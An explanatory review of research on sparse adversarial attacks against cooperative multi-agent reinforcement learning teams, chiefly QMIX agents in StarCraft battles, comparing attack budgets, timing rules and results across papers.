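# How few attacked steps and compromised agents defeat a cooperative multi-agent team

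## Cooperative teams, attack budgets and how damage is measured

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents, by trial and error, to maximise one reward that the whole team shares. *Sparse Adversarial Attack in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu and Zhang, 2022) lists traffic-light control, autonomous driving and wireless networking as applications, and notes that many existing methods guarantee a high reward only when every agent carries out its learned behaviour accurately. Machines can malfunction on their own or because of an adversary. Research on sparse attacks studies how little interference is enough to make a team fail, counting both the agents attacked and the time steps at which they are attacked. Most of the experiments use simulated battles and small navigation tasks, not deployed machines.

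### The team and its training

The usual formal model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. The environment has a true state that no agent sees in full. At each time step, every agent receives its own partial observation and picks an action based only on what it has seen and done so far. The combined actions move the environment to its next state, possibly with some randomness, and produce a single reward for the whole team. The team aims to maximise its total reward over an episode (one full run of the task), with a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less.

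An agent that learns alone in this setting struggles because its teammates keep changing while it learns. Researchers therefore often train the team centrally, in a simulator that exposes the full state, and then let each agent act on its own. *QMIX* (Rashid, Samvelyan et al., 2018) introduced the method of this kind that attackers have most often targeted. Each QMIX agent has a network with memory that takes in the agent's current observation and last action and outputs a Q-value for every available action. The Q-value is the agent's learned estimate of the future reward that follows that action. During training, a mixing network uses the full state to combine the Q-values of the agents' chosen actions into one team value, Q_tot.

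The mixing network obeys one restriction. Its weights cannot be negative, which ensures that

∂Q_tot / ∂Q_a ≥ 0 for every agent a.

In QMIX, a rise in one agent's Q-value never lowers the team value, Q_tot. So if each agent picks the action with its own highest Q-value, their combined actions also have the highest Q_tot, and the agents don't need the mixing network after training. Because of this restriction, QMIX cannot exactly represent a situation in which one agent's best action depends on what a teammate does at the same time. Some later designs, such as the one in *Beyond Monotonicity* (2025), drop the restriction.

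Training moves Q_tot towards the reward just received plus γ times the highest Q_tot available at the next step. Using the highest value assumes that every agent will choose its best action from then on. Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) point out in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the learned team value therefore predicts the reward poorly once a member misbehaves. Apart from random exploration during training, nothing prepares the other agents for a teammate that acts badly.

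### SMAC and its map names

Most attacks on QMIX take place in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, or SMAC (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019), a set of small battles built on the strategy game StarCraft II. Each unit on one side is a separate agent, and the game's scripted AI commands the other side. An agent can move in four directions, stop, or attack a particular enemy. It sees units within a radius of 9 and can shoot within a radius of 6. It can observe a teammate only if the teammate is alive and in range, so it cannot tell a dead teammate from a distant one, such as a compromised agent that has walked away.

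The map names abbreviate the units, with m for Marine, s for Stalker, z for Zealot and c for Colossus. A name with one part means that both armies are the same, so 3m is three Marines against three Marines. A name like 3s_vs_4z gives both sides, in this case three Stalkers against four Zealots. D4MARL's documentation page *StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC)* lists the number of agents and the longest permitted episode for each map.

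| Map | The team | Agents | Step limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 3 Marines | 3 | 60 |
| 8m | 8 Marines | 8 | 120 |
| 25m | 25 Marines | 25 | 150 |
| 2s3z | 2 Stalkers, 3 Zealots | 5 | 120 |
| 1c3s5z | 1 Colossus, 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | 9 | 180 |

A battle ends when one army is dead or the step limit is reached, and running out of time counts as a defeat. The main performance measure is the win rate, the share of test battles the team wins. The other common measure is the team reward. By default, a team earns points for the damage it deals, plus 10 for each kill and 200 for victory, and the total is scaled so that the maximum is near 20. A team that loses after hurting several enemies still earns some reward, so it can receive about half the maximum without winning any battles. The win rate shows whether the team failed, but once it reaches zero, only the reward can show whether one defeat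 was worse than another.

Both measures need a baseline. In the experiments of Samvelyan and colleagues, QMIX reached a median win rate of 100% on 3m, 8m and 2s3z. On 25m the median was 72%, and separate training runs ended anywhere from 0% to 100%. An attack on a team that would have lost anyway proves little, so Hu and Zhang used only maps on which QMIX already does well. WhiRL's *SMAC* code repository carries a warning that results are not always comparable between versions of StarCraft II, so the drop from a paper's own baseline is safer to compare across papers than the final win rate.

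### Where an attacker can interfere

An attacker can act on an agent at three places. An action attack replaces the action that the agent would have taken. An observation attack slightly changes the numbers that the agent receives as its view of the world, so that its own network picks a bad action. A message attack alters what one agent transmits to another, so it is possible only where agents communicate while they act. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) contrasts several methods that work this way with QMIX, whose agents need no communication after training. *SMACv2* (2022), which presents an improved successor to the SMAC benchmark, notes that SMAC gives units no explicit means of communication at test time. Message attacks therefore need other methods or other tasks.

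Replacing an agent's action is the strongest of these powers. Hu and Zhang concede this but defend it for rare attacks, since a faulty machine may act wrongly even when its sensors work, and a spy can do anything as long as it does not happen often enough to get the spy expelled. An observation attack assumes less control, but it has an additional budget that limits how much the input can be changed.

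Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. An attacker with white-box access can read the agents' networks and calculate which small change to an input will push an agent towards a chosen action. An attacker with black-box access can only watch or query the agents and learn from how they behave. The 2020 attack by Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues uses both, choosing the wrong actions with black-box access and then inducing them with white-box access.

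### Counting the interference

An attack can be sparse in time, across agents, or both. It is sparse in time if the attacker interferes at few steps of the episode, and sparse across agents if the attacker compromises few members of the team. An attack at every step is dense in time, even if it compromises only one agent.

The natural unit for comparing budgets is the agent-step: one agent altered at one time step. Hu and Zhang define their limit in almost these terms. They count every case, over all attacked agents and all steps, in which an agent's actual action differs from a*, the action it would have taken without the attack, and require the total to be at most N. Changing the actions of two agents at three steps each counts as six, as does changing one agent's action at six steps. An observation attack that disturbs an agent's input without changing its action adds nothing to this total,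 so a count of disturbed inputs can be higher than a count of changed actions for the same attack.

Raw counts do not travel well between a team of three and a team of 25. A simple correction divides by the size of the team and the length of the episode. If the attacker alters k of n agents at m of T steps, then

F = (k/n)(m/T).

If an attacker alters 1 agent in a team of 5 at 5 steps of a 50-step episode, then F = (1/5)(5/50) = 0.02. The attacker has altered 5 of the episode's 5 × 50 = 250 agent-steps, or 2%. When the number of altered agents varies from step to step, F is the total number of altered agent-steps divided by nT. A dense attack on one agent always has F = 1/n, which is 0.33 on 3m and 0.04 on 25m.

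The choice of T needs care. If a battle on 3m lasts 30 steps, dividing by the limit of 60 instead of the actual length halves F. Deaths also distort F, because a dead SMAC unit can take only a null action, yet its remaining steps still count in the denominator. Late in a battle, the attacker may therefore control a much larger share of the living team than F indicates.

F also counts all agent-steps equally, although attacking some does more damage than attacking others. A small game that Rashid and colleagues devised to test QMIX shows this, though they did not attack it. Two agents play for two steps. At the first step, Agent 1 alone decides which of two payoff tables will apply at the second. One table pays 7 whatever the agents do. The other pays 8 if both choose action B, 1 if only one of them does, and 0 if neither does. QMIX learns to get the 8. Now suppose an attacker can change one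 action of one agent, so that F = (1/2)(1/2) = 0.25. Changing Agent 2's action at the first step has no effect. Changing Agent 1's action at the first step leaves the team with 7 instead of 8. Changing either agent's action at the second step cuts the reward from 8 to 1. The same budget can therefore cause a loss of anywhere from 0 to 7 points. Much of the research on sparse attacks tries to find the most damaging agent-steps in games too large to write out in full.

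### Two starting points

The question of when to attack came first, for agents that act alone. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, wanted to lower an agent's total reward while disturbing its observations at no more than a fixed number of steps. An exact answer is out of reach for any but the shortest episodes. With L steps there are 2^L possible sets of steps to attack, and each disturbance changes everything that the agent sees afterwards. They settled for a rule of thumb. At each step, compute

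c(s) = (probability of the agent's most likely action) − (probability of its least likely action),

and attack whenever c(s) reaches a threshold β. For an agent that has Q-values instead of probabilities, a standard formula (the softmax) converts one into the other. The reasoning is that an agent with a strong preference is probably at a moment where the choice matters. In the video game Pong the gap is small while the ball is far from the paddle, and large when the agent must move up at once or miss. When the rule fires, the attacker computes a very small change to the screen image that makes the agent choose its least preferred action.

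The tests covered five Atari games and agents trained with two methods. Averaged over the games, attacking 25% of the steps lowered the reward as much as attacking every step. The attacker did not set this percentage in advance, because β controls the number of attacked steps only indirectly. With a single agent, k/n is 1, so F = 0.25, more than ten times the value in the worked example above.

That work attacked a single agent, so it did not address which agent to attack. The rule does not extend easily to a team, because a wide gap for one Marine shows how strongly that Marine prefers one action, not whether its mistake would hurt the team more than another Marine's. Hu and Zhang later proved with a counterexample that the rule can fail even for one agent.

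In 2020, Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (the lead author is a different Lin) published what they believed to be the first study of cooperative agents under attack. They trained a QMIX team on 2s3z and chose one of its two Stalkers as the victim before the battle began. First, the attacker used reinforcement learning to train a policy that picked, at every step, the Stalker action that would most reduce the team's reward over the whole battle. The other four agents kept their trained behaviour, so the attacker could treat them as part of the environment. Then the attacker altered the Stalker's observation until the Stalker's own network chose that action. To do this, it searched for pairs of input features that, when changed together, would raise the Q-value of the wanted action and lower the others. If the Stalker still chose a different action, the attacker made the change larger.

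Some wrong actions are hard to induce because the agent rates them far below its preferred action. The better version of the attack therefore penalized the squared gap between the two actions' Q-values when training the attacker. The rationale was that the Stalker need not take the worst action every time, as long as it does so at the steps that hurt the team most. This is close to an argument for attacking at only a few steps, but the attack still ran throughout the battle.

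The team's reward fell from 20 to 9.4 and its win rate from 98.9% to 0%. The changes to an observation summed to 8.3 on average, across 96 features that each range from −1 to 1. On this map, and with white-box access, altering the observations reduced the reward by 10.62 points, almost as much as the 10.65 lost when the attacker controlled the Stalker directly.

Simpler attacks did nearly as much damage as the learned one that cut the win rate to zero. When Lin and colleagues made the Stalker act at random, the team won only 3.4% of 500 battles and its reward was 11.10. When the Stalker took the action with its own lowest Q-value, the win rate was 1%, and replays showed it walking out of the enemy's sight and hiding until its side had lost, which left four units fighting five. Most of the damage seems to come from losing a useful fighter in an even battle, and the learned policy adds comparatively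 little. The result is therefore good evidence that a QMIX team on 2s3z needs both of its Stalkers to win, but weaker evidence about how sophisticated an attacker has to be.

The attack also has a large budget by the measure above. Attacking one agent of five at every step gives F = 0.2, ten times the worked example. The experiment did not vary the number of attacked steps. It also fixed the victim in advance, because a real adversary may gain access to only one node of a system. It therefore did not show whether attacking a Zealot would have worked as well as attacking a Stalker, or whether attacking a few steps would have done as much damage as attacking throughout the battle.

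## A learned attack on a few agents at a few steps

The attack on the Stalker did not show how few steps an attacker needs or whether attacking another unit would have worked as well. Hu and Zhang addressed these questions in 2022, in what they believe is the first study of sparse attacks on cooperative teams. Their attacker directly controls a few chosen agents and learns when to change their actions and which actions to substitute.

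### A price on every changed action

The attacker first settles which m of the team's n agents to attack. Call this set k. The other agents keep their trained behaviour. Hu and Zhang then state the task as

minimise E[ Σ_t R(s_t, a_k,t , a*_−k,t) ]

subject to Σ_i Σ_t 1[a_i,t ≠ a*_i,t] ≤ N, where i runs over the agents in k.

At step t, the attacker chooses the victims' actions a_k,t, and the other agents take the actions a*_−k,t that their own policies select. The term 1[…] equals 1 if the attacker changes an action and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the agent-steps with changed actions.

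Learning under a hard limit is awkward, and somebody has to pick N. Hu and Zhang wanted to know whether a little interference is enough, which doesn't require the best attack for one particular N. So they replaced the limit with a penalty:

minimise E[ Σ_t R(s_t, a_k,t , a*_−k,t) + λ Σ_i Σ_t 1[a_i,t ≠ a*_i,t] ].

λ is the attacker's penalty for each changed action, in points of team reward. If the experiments kept SMAC's default scale, on which a perfect battle earns about 20 points, then λ = 1 makes an extra change worthwhile only if it lowers the team's expected reward by more than one point. The experiments use values of λ from 0.001 to 5, and higher values generally lead to fewer changes.

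The two problems are closely related. Suppose the best attacker at some λ averages four changes per battle. Then no attacker that averages four or fewer can do more damage, because it would have had a lower penalised total and would itself have been the best attacker. But four is only an average, and a single battle may have more. The experimenter also cannot set a budget of four directly, only adjust λ and see what average the training produces. *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) had already introduced an attacker that learns when to attack a single agent and which wrong action to make it take. According to Hu and Zhang, that method enforces a hard cap, and any attack beyond the cap fails.

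The penalised problem is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, with the unattacked agents as part of the environment, as in the 2020 attack. The attacker's reward at each step is

r′ = −r − λ × (number of victims whose action changed at this step).

During training, the attacker's networks pick an action for each victim, usually the one they rate highest and sometimes a random one. The battle then advances one step, and the algorithm computes r′ and stores the result. It later updates the networks on samples of these stored steps. The attacker does not decide separately whether to attack. If it picks the action the victim would have taken anyway, it receives no penalty. In the published algorithm, however, the attacker's network does not receive the victim's intended action as an input, so it has to learn to copy the victim's normal behaviour at every step where it does not attack.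 A copying mistake counts as an attack even if it does no harm, so the reported numbers may be slightly higher than a perfect attacker would need.

Hu and Zhang also trained the attacker with QMIX, even when it had only one victim and so no values to combine. They used the mixing network because it has access to the full state during training. Rashid and colleagues explain that the state goes into small auxiliary networks that output the mixing weights, rather than through the mixing network, so the combined value can rise or fall with any feature of the state. After training, the attacker needs only what each victim sees.

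They call the result the optimal sparse attack, although the trained network may fall short of the optimum. With several victims, the attacker also has QMIX's restriction, so it cannot exactly represent cases where one victim's most damaging action depends on what another victim does at the same moment.

### Two games in which Q-values mislead an attacker

Earlier attacks avoided part of this learning by using the victim's Q-values as a guide. Hu and Zhang built two small games to show where this approach fails.

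In the first game, a single agent makes a series of choices between actions 0 and 1. Different sequences never lead to the same state, so the game is a branching tree, and the agent gets its reward only at the end. The best sequence earns 50. Three points in the tree matter:

- Point A lies on the best path. If the attacker changes the action here, the agent can still earn 48 at most.
- Point B lies further along the same path. A change here leaves the agent with at most 49.
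- Point C is the last choice on the path to that 49. One action earns 49 and the other earns −100.

Every other ending is worth between 0 and 47 points. An attacker with two changes should use them at B and C. The change at B lowers the agent's score by only one point, but the agent then tries to reach the ending worth 49, which takes it to C, where the second change lowers its score by another 149.

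An attacker who follows the 2017 timing rule of Lin and colleagues never gets the agent to the −100. The gap between the agent's Q-values is 50 − 48 = 2 at A and 50 − 49 = 1 at B, and turning the Q-values into probabilities keeps that order. Any threshold low enough to trigger an attack at B also triggers one at A, which comes first, and a change at A puts the −100 out of reach. B has the smallest gap on the whole best path, because a change at any step other than A or B leaves the agent with at most 47. The gap at C is very large, but the agent never reaches C unless it is attacked at B.

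The second game concerns which action to force. At A, the agent has three actions, with Q-values of 50, 49 and 48. It reaches the ending worth −100 if it takes the action with Q-value 49 and then, as in the first game, makes one more wrong choice at the last step. An attacker who always forces the action with the lowest Q-value picks the one with 48, after which the agent cannot end up with less than 0.

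Both failures have the same cause. A Q-value estimates the most that the agent can still earn if it plays perfectly from then on. An attacker that can make more changes later should instead force the action that leads to the lowest return once those changes are made. With only one change left, the action with the lowest Q-value is the right choice, provided that the estimates are accurate. Their accuracy is doubtful in a QMIX team, because training fits the combined team value to the reward and not each agent's own Q-value.

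These constructed one-player games prove only that the two shortcuts can fail. Whether the shortcuts fail in practice depends on how often a trained team's mistakes combine in this way, and the answer differed between maps in the StarCraft experiments.

### Battles with one attacked agent

Hu and Zhang trained QMIX teams on eight SMAC maps and trained attackers against them. They measured each attacker by the team's win rate over 1,000 battles and the average number of actions changed, and compared their attackers with four simpler ones. Two of these attack at random steps, one forcing a random action and the other forcing the victim's lowest-Q action. The other two always force the lowest-Q action, but one uses the 2017 timing rule and the other learns when to attack. On a few maps, they also tested a dense attacker that forces the lowest-Q action at every step.

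The fourth, fixed-action attacker is the closest rival, and it comes from work on single agents. In *RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness*, Behzadan and Hsu (2019) describe a matching scheme in which the attacker learns whether to interfere at each step, is penalized 1 for each interference and receives the agent's lost reward at the end. They tried it on CartPole, in which an agent balances a pole on a cart for up to 500 steps by pushing the cart left or right. Between 7 and 9 forced errors per episode lowered the agents' scores by about 490 of the 500 points. The agent earns a point for each step that the pole stays up, so the pole was falling after 9 to 12 steps. The attacker had interfered at most of those steps, so the attack was not sparse. CartPole also has only two actions, which makes the lowest-Q action the only wrong one available, so the test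 could not have exposed the weakness in the second game above.

The table gives the main results for one attacked agent in simulated battles. Each range covers the three training runs Hu and Zhang reported, and the last two columns give the fixed-action attacker's results.

| Map and victim | Wins without attack | Wins, learned attack | Changed actions / battle length | Wins, fixed action | Changed actions / battle length |
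|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m, a Marine | 97.2% | 0% | 4.3 / 23 | 0% | 4.0 / 40 |
| 8m, a Marine | 87.9% | 0.1–0.2% | 5.0–7.2 / 26–27 | 0.6% | 6.4 / 100 |
| 1c3s5z, the Colossus | 99.5% | 0–0.1% | 4.0–4.1 / 44–46 | 2.5% | 4.6 / 49 |
| so_many_baneling, a Zealot | 95.0% | 6.6–8.4% | 4.7 / 24 | 53.6% | 7.2 / 25 |
| 2s3z, a Stalker | 97.5% | 0.4–0.5% | 10.9–11.5 / 120 | 22.1% | 32.7 / 88 |
| 3s_vs_4z, a Stalker | 90.8% | 56.5–59.9% | 9.4–16.0 / 165–171 | 78.6% | 16.0 / 151 |

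On 3m, changing about four of one Marine's actions is enough to make the team lose every battle. When Hu and Zhang raised λ from 1 to 5, the attacker changed about 3.5 actions and the team won 1.4 to 1.8% of the time. On the two Marine maps, the fixed-action attacker did just as well, so learning which action to force added almost nothing.

On 8m, the team won 71.4% of its battles with random actions at a quarter of the steps, and 33.7% with lowest-Q actions at the same rate. Choosing the moments by the timing rule, again for about a quarter of the steps, lowered the win rate to 24.1%, and learned moments lowered it to 0.6%. Timing matters a great deal on this map, and the rule captures only a little of its effect.

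The results are very different on the so_many_baneling map, where seven Zealots face 32 Banelings that run at their targets and explode. Random attackers barely hurt the team. The timing rule left it winning 78% with 11.4 changes, and learned timing with a fixed action left it winning 53.6% with 7.2. The attacker that also learned its actions brought wins down to about 8% with 4.7 changes. Samvelyan and colleagues describe the winning tactic as spreading out so that each explosion hits few Zealots. The most harmful mistake may therefore be a step in a particular direction that the victim's lowest Q-value does not identify, but Hu and Zhang do not report what their attackers made the agents do.

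The share of attacked steps can be misleading because it depends on how long the battle lasts. On 8m, the fixed-action attacker altered 6.4 of about 100 steps, or 6%, while the learned attacker altered 19 to 26% of about 27 steps. The learned attacker's share was three to four times as high, but the two made about the same number of changes.

On 2s3z, the attack on one Stalker produced battles averaging about 119.6 steps. The limit on this map is 120, so the team must have lost nearly every battle by running out of time. The Stalker may have survived out of the enemy's reach after its teammates died, which would resemble the hiding that Lin and colleagues saw in their 2020 replays, or the two sides may have stopped fighting. Either way, about 11 changed actions affected more than 100 further steps. A changed action can put an agent in a position that it rarely met in training, and its own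 network may then keep choosing poor actions without another intervention.

The attack was much weaker on 3s_vs_4z, even though it controlled a third of the team. On this map, three Stalkers must keep retreating and shooting to beat four Zealots. Lowering λ from 0.1 to 0.01 roughly doubled the number of changes to between 20 and 24, but the team still won 46 to 49% of its battles. The fixed-action attacker did worse, and the timing rule needed about 31 changes to bring wins down to 66.2%.

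### The type of agent and the number of agents

On 1c3s5z, where the team has one Colossus, three Stalkers and five Zealots, which agents the attacker controlled mattered more than how many. When the attacker changed four of the Colossus's actions, the team lost practically every battle. When it instead controlled a Stalker and a Zealot together and changed about 30 actions, the team still won 48 to 50% of battles. With λ at 0.01, the attacker changed 103 to 116 actions across the two units, and the team still won 25 to 30%.

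Attacking either of those smaller units alone had little effect. With the Zealot as victim, roughly ten changes left the team winning about 93% of the time, and more than 40 changes left it winning 77 to 80%. With the Stalker, 13 to 15 changes left it winning about 84%. Forcing the Stalker to take its lowest-Q action at every step cut the win rate to 78.4%, a slightly stronger effect than the learned attack had on most runs. Hu and Zhang call their result on this unit "just so-so". They attribute the contrast to the Colossus being a large unit that contributes more to the team.

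The results on 2s3z are also relevant to the question that the 2020 attack left open. If Hu and Zhang number the units in the order of the map's name, as they do on 1c3s5z, their Agent 1 is a Stalker and their Agent 2 is a Zealot. Attacking Agent 2 also worked. About 22 to 24 changes cut wins to zero, and 12.5 to 14 changes left wins at 1.5 to 11.1%, depending on the training run. In that case, a Zealot can be a critical member of a team of five and a minor member of a team of nine that has a Colossus. A plausible reason is that QMIX teams win on 2s3z by having their Zealots intercept the enemy's Zealots before they reach the Stalkers, as Samvelyan and colleagues found.

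Adding a second victim on 2s3z increased the number of changes the attacker made to bring the win rate below 1%, from about 11 with one Stalker to a total of 18 to 20 with one Stalker and one Zealot. On 8m, the attacker made 3.5 to 3.8 changes in total across two Marines, fewer than in any single-Marine attack in the tables, but the team still won 8 to 13% of the time.

One agent matters less on the 25m map because the team is larger. The team won 98.4% of its battles without an attack and 66 to 74% when a learned attacker controlled one of its 25 Marines at 65 to 82% of the steps. Hu and Zhang say the learned attackers beat the simpler ones, but the evidence is thin. The team won 71.8% of its battles when the attacker forced the lowest-Q action at every step and 70.7% against the fixed-action attacker. It won 73.8% against one of the learned attackers, so that attacker was weaker than both.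 A 70% win rate over 1,000 battles has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points from chance alone, before counting differences between training runs.

Spreading the changes over more Marines worked much better. With three victims and about 11 changes in all, the team won 44 to 45% of its battles. With five victims, each altered at only 3.5 to 4 of about 58 steps, it won 16 to 19%. The other attackers were much less effective on the same five Marines, although the two strongest made more changes. The team won 42.8% of its battles against the timing rule, which made about 30 changes, and 35.9% against the fixed-action attacker, which made 56, including 36.5 on a single Marine. When lowest-Q actions were forced at random on 7% of the steps, the team won 89.4%.

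In bane_vs_bane, both sides have 20 Zerglings and 4 Banelings, and the QMIX team won 84% of the time without an attack. Attacking one agent made little difference, with win rates of 76 to 82%. Attacking five of the 24 agents cut the win rate to between 20 and 27%, but the attack was hardly sparse in time, because one of the five, Agent 0, was attacked at 87 to 120 of roughly 165 steps.

Hu and Zhang repeated parts of the experiment on teams trained with two related methods. VDN adds up the agents' Q-values, and QTRAN allows a wider range of team values than QMIX does. On 1c3s5z, controlling the Colossus cut a VDN team's win rate to about 4% with 5 changes and a QTRAN team's to zero with 4. On 25m, the VDN team was more fragile than the QMIX team. Attacking three Marines cut its win rate to 11 to 14%, and attacking five cut it to about 1%, with 21 changes in all. The weakness is therefore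 not specific to QMIX's mixing network, although all three methods train their agents to rely on the best behaviour of the others.

### What the budgets leave out

Hu and Zhang's abstract makes the attack look sparser than their tables show. It gives "1 of 8 or 5 of 25" as examples of the agents attacked and "3 of total 40 timesteps" as an example of the steps, so a reader could easily conclude that they defeated a team of eight by attacking one member at three steps of forty. No experiment in the tables fits that description. On 8m, the map with eight agents, the attack on one Marine took 5 to 7 steps of about 27, a much larger share. The nearest match for 3 of 40 is the attack on the Colossus on 1c3s5z with λ = 5, which took about 3.5 steps of 46, but that team has nine members. The abstract's figures seem to be loose illustrations from different maps.

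The attacker also has a great deal of power at each step it attacks, because it replaces the agent's actions outright. *SAJA* (2025), which proposes attacking observations and actions together, lists this attack among the methods that manipulate an agent's output. On 2s3z, Lin and colleagues did nearly as much damage by attacking a Stalker's observations as by controlling it directly, but their attack ran throughout the battle. An attack on only a few steps has less room for failure, because a victim that resists one particular wrong action at one of four steps may save the battle. Hu and Zhang did not test whether observation attacks could make agents take the actions their attack chose.

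The attacker also gets to practise before the test against the team it will face, in the same simulator and with access to the full state during training. *SMACv2* criticises the original SMAC for having too little randomness. If battles unfold in much the same way each time, an attacker can learn that a certain moment is critical on this map without learning to recognise critical moments in general. Four attacked steps might therefore not be enough in a task that varies more from run to run. The teams, however, had no chance to prepare for the attack. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that when attackers hit one agent at a time without coordinating successive attacks, the teammates can learn to compensate.

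Hu and Zhang trained each attacker five times, dropped the runs with the highest and lowest win rates, and reported the other three. Those three are the median and the two quartiles, which Samvelyan and colleagues recommend reporting, though from more than ten runs. Dropping the extremes hides the attacker's worst case, so readers can't tell whether one training run in five failed to find a good attack. The remaining runs could still differ a lot. With three victims on bane_vs_bane, they left the team winning 27.4%, 41.3% and 44.9% of its games. The tables also give only one result for each fixed-action attacker, so a learned attacker's narrow win over one means little, but the large gaps on so_many_baneling and 25m are much harder to attribute to luck.

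The largest omission is that the attack does not choose its own victims. Hu and Zhang fixed them before training, taking Agent 0 on 3m and 3s_vs_4z, choosing by unit type on 2s3z and 1c3s5z, and picking at random on the other four maps. The 1c3s5z results show how much this choice can matter. Hu and Zhang suggest moving the set k inside the minimisation, so that the attacker picks its victims as well as its actions. They note that this would make the task a mixed integer programming problem, which combines discrete choices with continuous optimisation. Trying every set is feasible for one victim in a team of nine, but five victims in a team of 25 give 53,130 possible sets, each of which would need its own trained attacker. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (2025) proposes a method that selects the most important agent adaptively, using imitations of the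 victims in place of networks that the attacker cannot read.

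## Exact and provable budgets in small games and bandits

The best attack on a StarCraft team is too hard to compute exactly, so Hu and Zhang fixed the victims in advance and penalized the attacker for each changed action. In a game small enough to list every state, the attacker can choose the agents, steps and actions together under a hard limit.

### A recursion that keeps track of the budget

Suppose the attacker knows the game and the agents' trained policies. Let V_t(s, b) be the lowest expected reward to which the attacker can hold the team from step t onwards, when the game is in state s and b agent-steps of budget remain. Then

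V_t(s, b) = min E[ r_t + V_{t+1}(s′, b − c) ], with V_{T+1} = 0.

The minimum is over every set of at most b agents to alter and every action to force on them. Here c is the number of agents in the set, r_t is the team's reward at this step, and s′ is the next state. The attacker solves the last step first, where saving budget has no value, and works backwards. At each earlier step, the attacker compares the damage from attacking now with the damage the same agent-steps could do later.

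The recursion doesn't need to go through every possible set of attacked steps, because earlier attacks matter only through the state they led to and the budget they used. Having to check every set was the obstacle that led Lin and colleagues to their rule of thumb in 2017.

It needs a list of states, and s must include everything that affects the agents' later choices, including the memory inside a QMIX agent's network. The number of joint actions that could be forced also grows quickly with team size. On 8m, a living Marine has up to 13 actions (four moves, stopping, and shooting at one of eight enemies), so the team has up to 13^8, or about 816 million, joint actions at every step. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that an attacker can compute the best attack on a single victim in time polynomial in the size of the problem, by treating the victim and its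 environment as one new decision problem and applying any standard planning method. For a team, that size grows exponentially with the number of agents.

### An illustration with three agents and three steps

In a hypothetical game, three agents play three steps that pay 1, 1 and 10 points. A step pays only if at least two agents act, and an attacked agent does not act. The attacker therefore needs two agent-steps to remove the pay from any one step. The table gives the team's remaining reward for each attack budget.

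| Budget in agent-steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 3 only | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Steps 2 and 3 | 11 | 11 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole game, best attack | 12 | 12 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Whole game, adding one agent-step at a time | 12 | 12 | 11 | 11 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The first three rows come from working backwards through the recursion. With a budget of two at step 1, the attacker can stop two agents immediately, which uses up the budget and leaves the team with 11 points. Or it can wait, which gives the team the first point but keeps the full budget for step 2, after which the team gets 1 more point (second row). Waiting leaves the team with 2 points in total, so the attacker waits.

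The last row shows a search that repeatedly adds the agent-step that lowers the reward most, given those it has already picked. Its first choice has no effect, since the team never loses points when only one agent is missing. If it breaks such ties by choosing the earliest step where the team still earns points, it starts on step 1. It then attacks a second agent on step 1, because that is the only step where one more agent-step lowers the reward. With two agent-steps, it removes 1 point, while the best attack removes 10. Searches of this kind are common for large teams, but they are reliable only if early choices reveal something about the value of later ones.

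Attacking a random pair of agent-steps does no better. Of the 36 possible pairs, 27 fall on two different steps and do no harm. Averaged over all 36 pairs, the team loses exactly 1 point.

The game also shows that the penalty in Hu and Zhang's method can miss sensible budgets, such as four changes. If the attacker loses λ points for each agent-step it changes, its best choice is no changes when λ is above 5, two when λ is between 0.5 and 5, and six when λ is below 0.5. No value of λ makes four the single best choice. Small adjustments to λ can therefore cause large jumps in the number of changes.

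### Two attackers with separate budgets

The closest published method to this recursion for several victims is in *Optimal Cost Constrained Adversarial Attacks for Multiple Agent Systems* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which drops the usual assumption of one central attacker. Several attackers each have their own budget, and each uses a different amount of it for each victim. At the start of a time step, the attackers try to alter a victim's observation so that it indicates the wrong state, and the victim then takes the action that would be best in that state.

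In the first of the two versions they solved, each attacker receives one budget for the whole game. The state in the recursion then consists of the victims' true states, their false states and every attacker's unspent budget. For each combination, the method tries every pairing of attackers with victims and every false state, and keeps the choice with the lowest expected total reward.

In the second version, the budgets refill at every step and the attackers can't save them. Unspent budget no longer needs to be part of the state, but the attackers must decide how to divide their resources among the victims at each step. If attacker j spends x_ij on victim i, the chance of fooling victim i is

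min{ Σ_j x_ij / C_ij , 1 },

where C_ij measures how hard that victim is for that attacker to fool. (The published formula has a maximum in place of the minimum, but the accompanying explanation describes a minimum.) The method solves this division as a constrained optimisation for every state and uses dynamic programming between steps.

The test game had two attackers, two victims and five steps. The victims could go left, go right or stay among three locations on a circle, and each move succeeded with probability 0.8. When each attacker had a budget of 10 for the whole game and each attack used between 1 and 3 units, the best attack left the victims with about 51% of their normal reward, or about 61% of what they earned when the attackers chose at random. With refilling budgets of 0.8 and 0.5, it left them with about 28% of their normal reward, or about 52% of what they earned under random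 attacks.

These budgets were loose. Two victims over five steps make ten agent-steps, and two budgets of 10 cover attacks on all ten at the stated costs. In the refilling version, C_ij was the cube of the distance between attacker and victim plus 0.0001, so fooling a victim at an attacker's own location used almost none of the budget. The attackers stood at two of the three locations and could fool both victims at any step unless both victims were at the third. The test confirms that the method beats random attacks, but it does not show how much damage a scarce budget can do. Lu and colleagues don't report how many agent-steps their attackers used.

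The victims also differ from a cooperative team because each one is selfish and earns its own reward. Fooling one therefore doesn't stop another from earning its reward, whereas it can in the three-agent illustration. The victims are linked only because attacks on all of them count against the same budgets.

In a follow-up, *Camouflage Adversarial Attacks on Multiple Agent Systems* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the attackers disguise objects, so all the victims see the same false picture. The attackers share one budget that refills at each step. A common disguise can't do more damage than fooling each victim separately. Lu and colleagues prove a bound on how much less damage it does, and this bound is small when the same deception hurts all the victims about equally.

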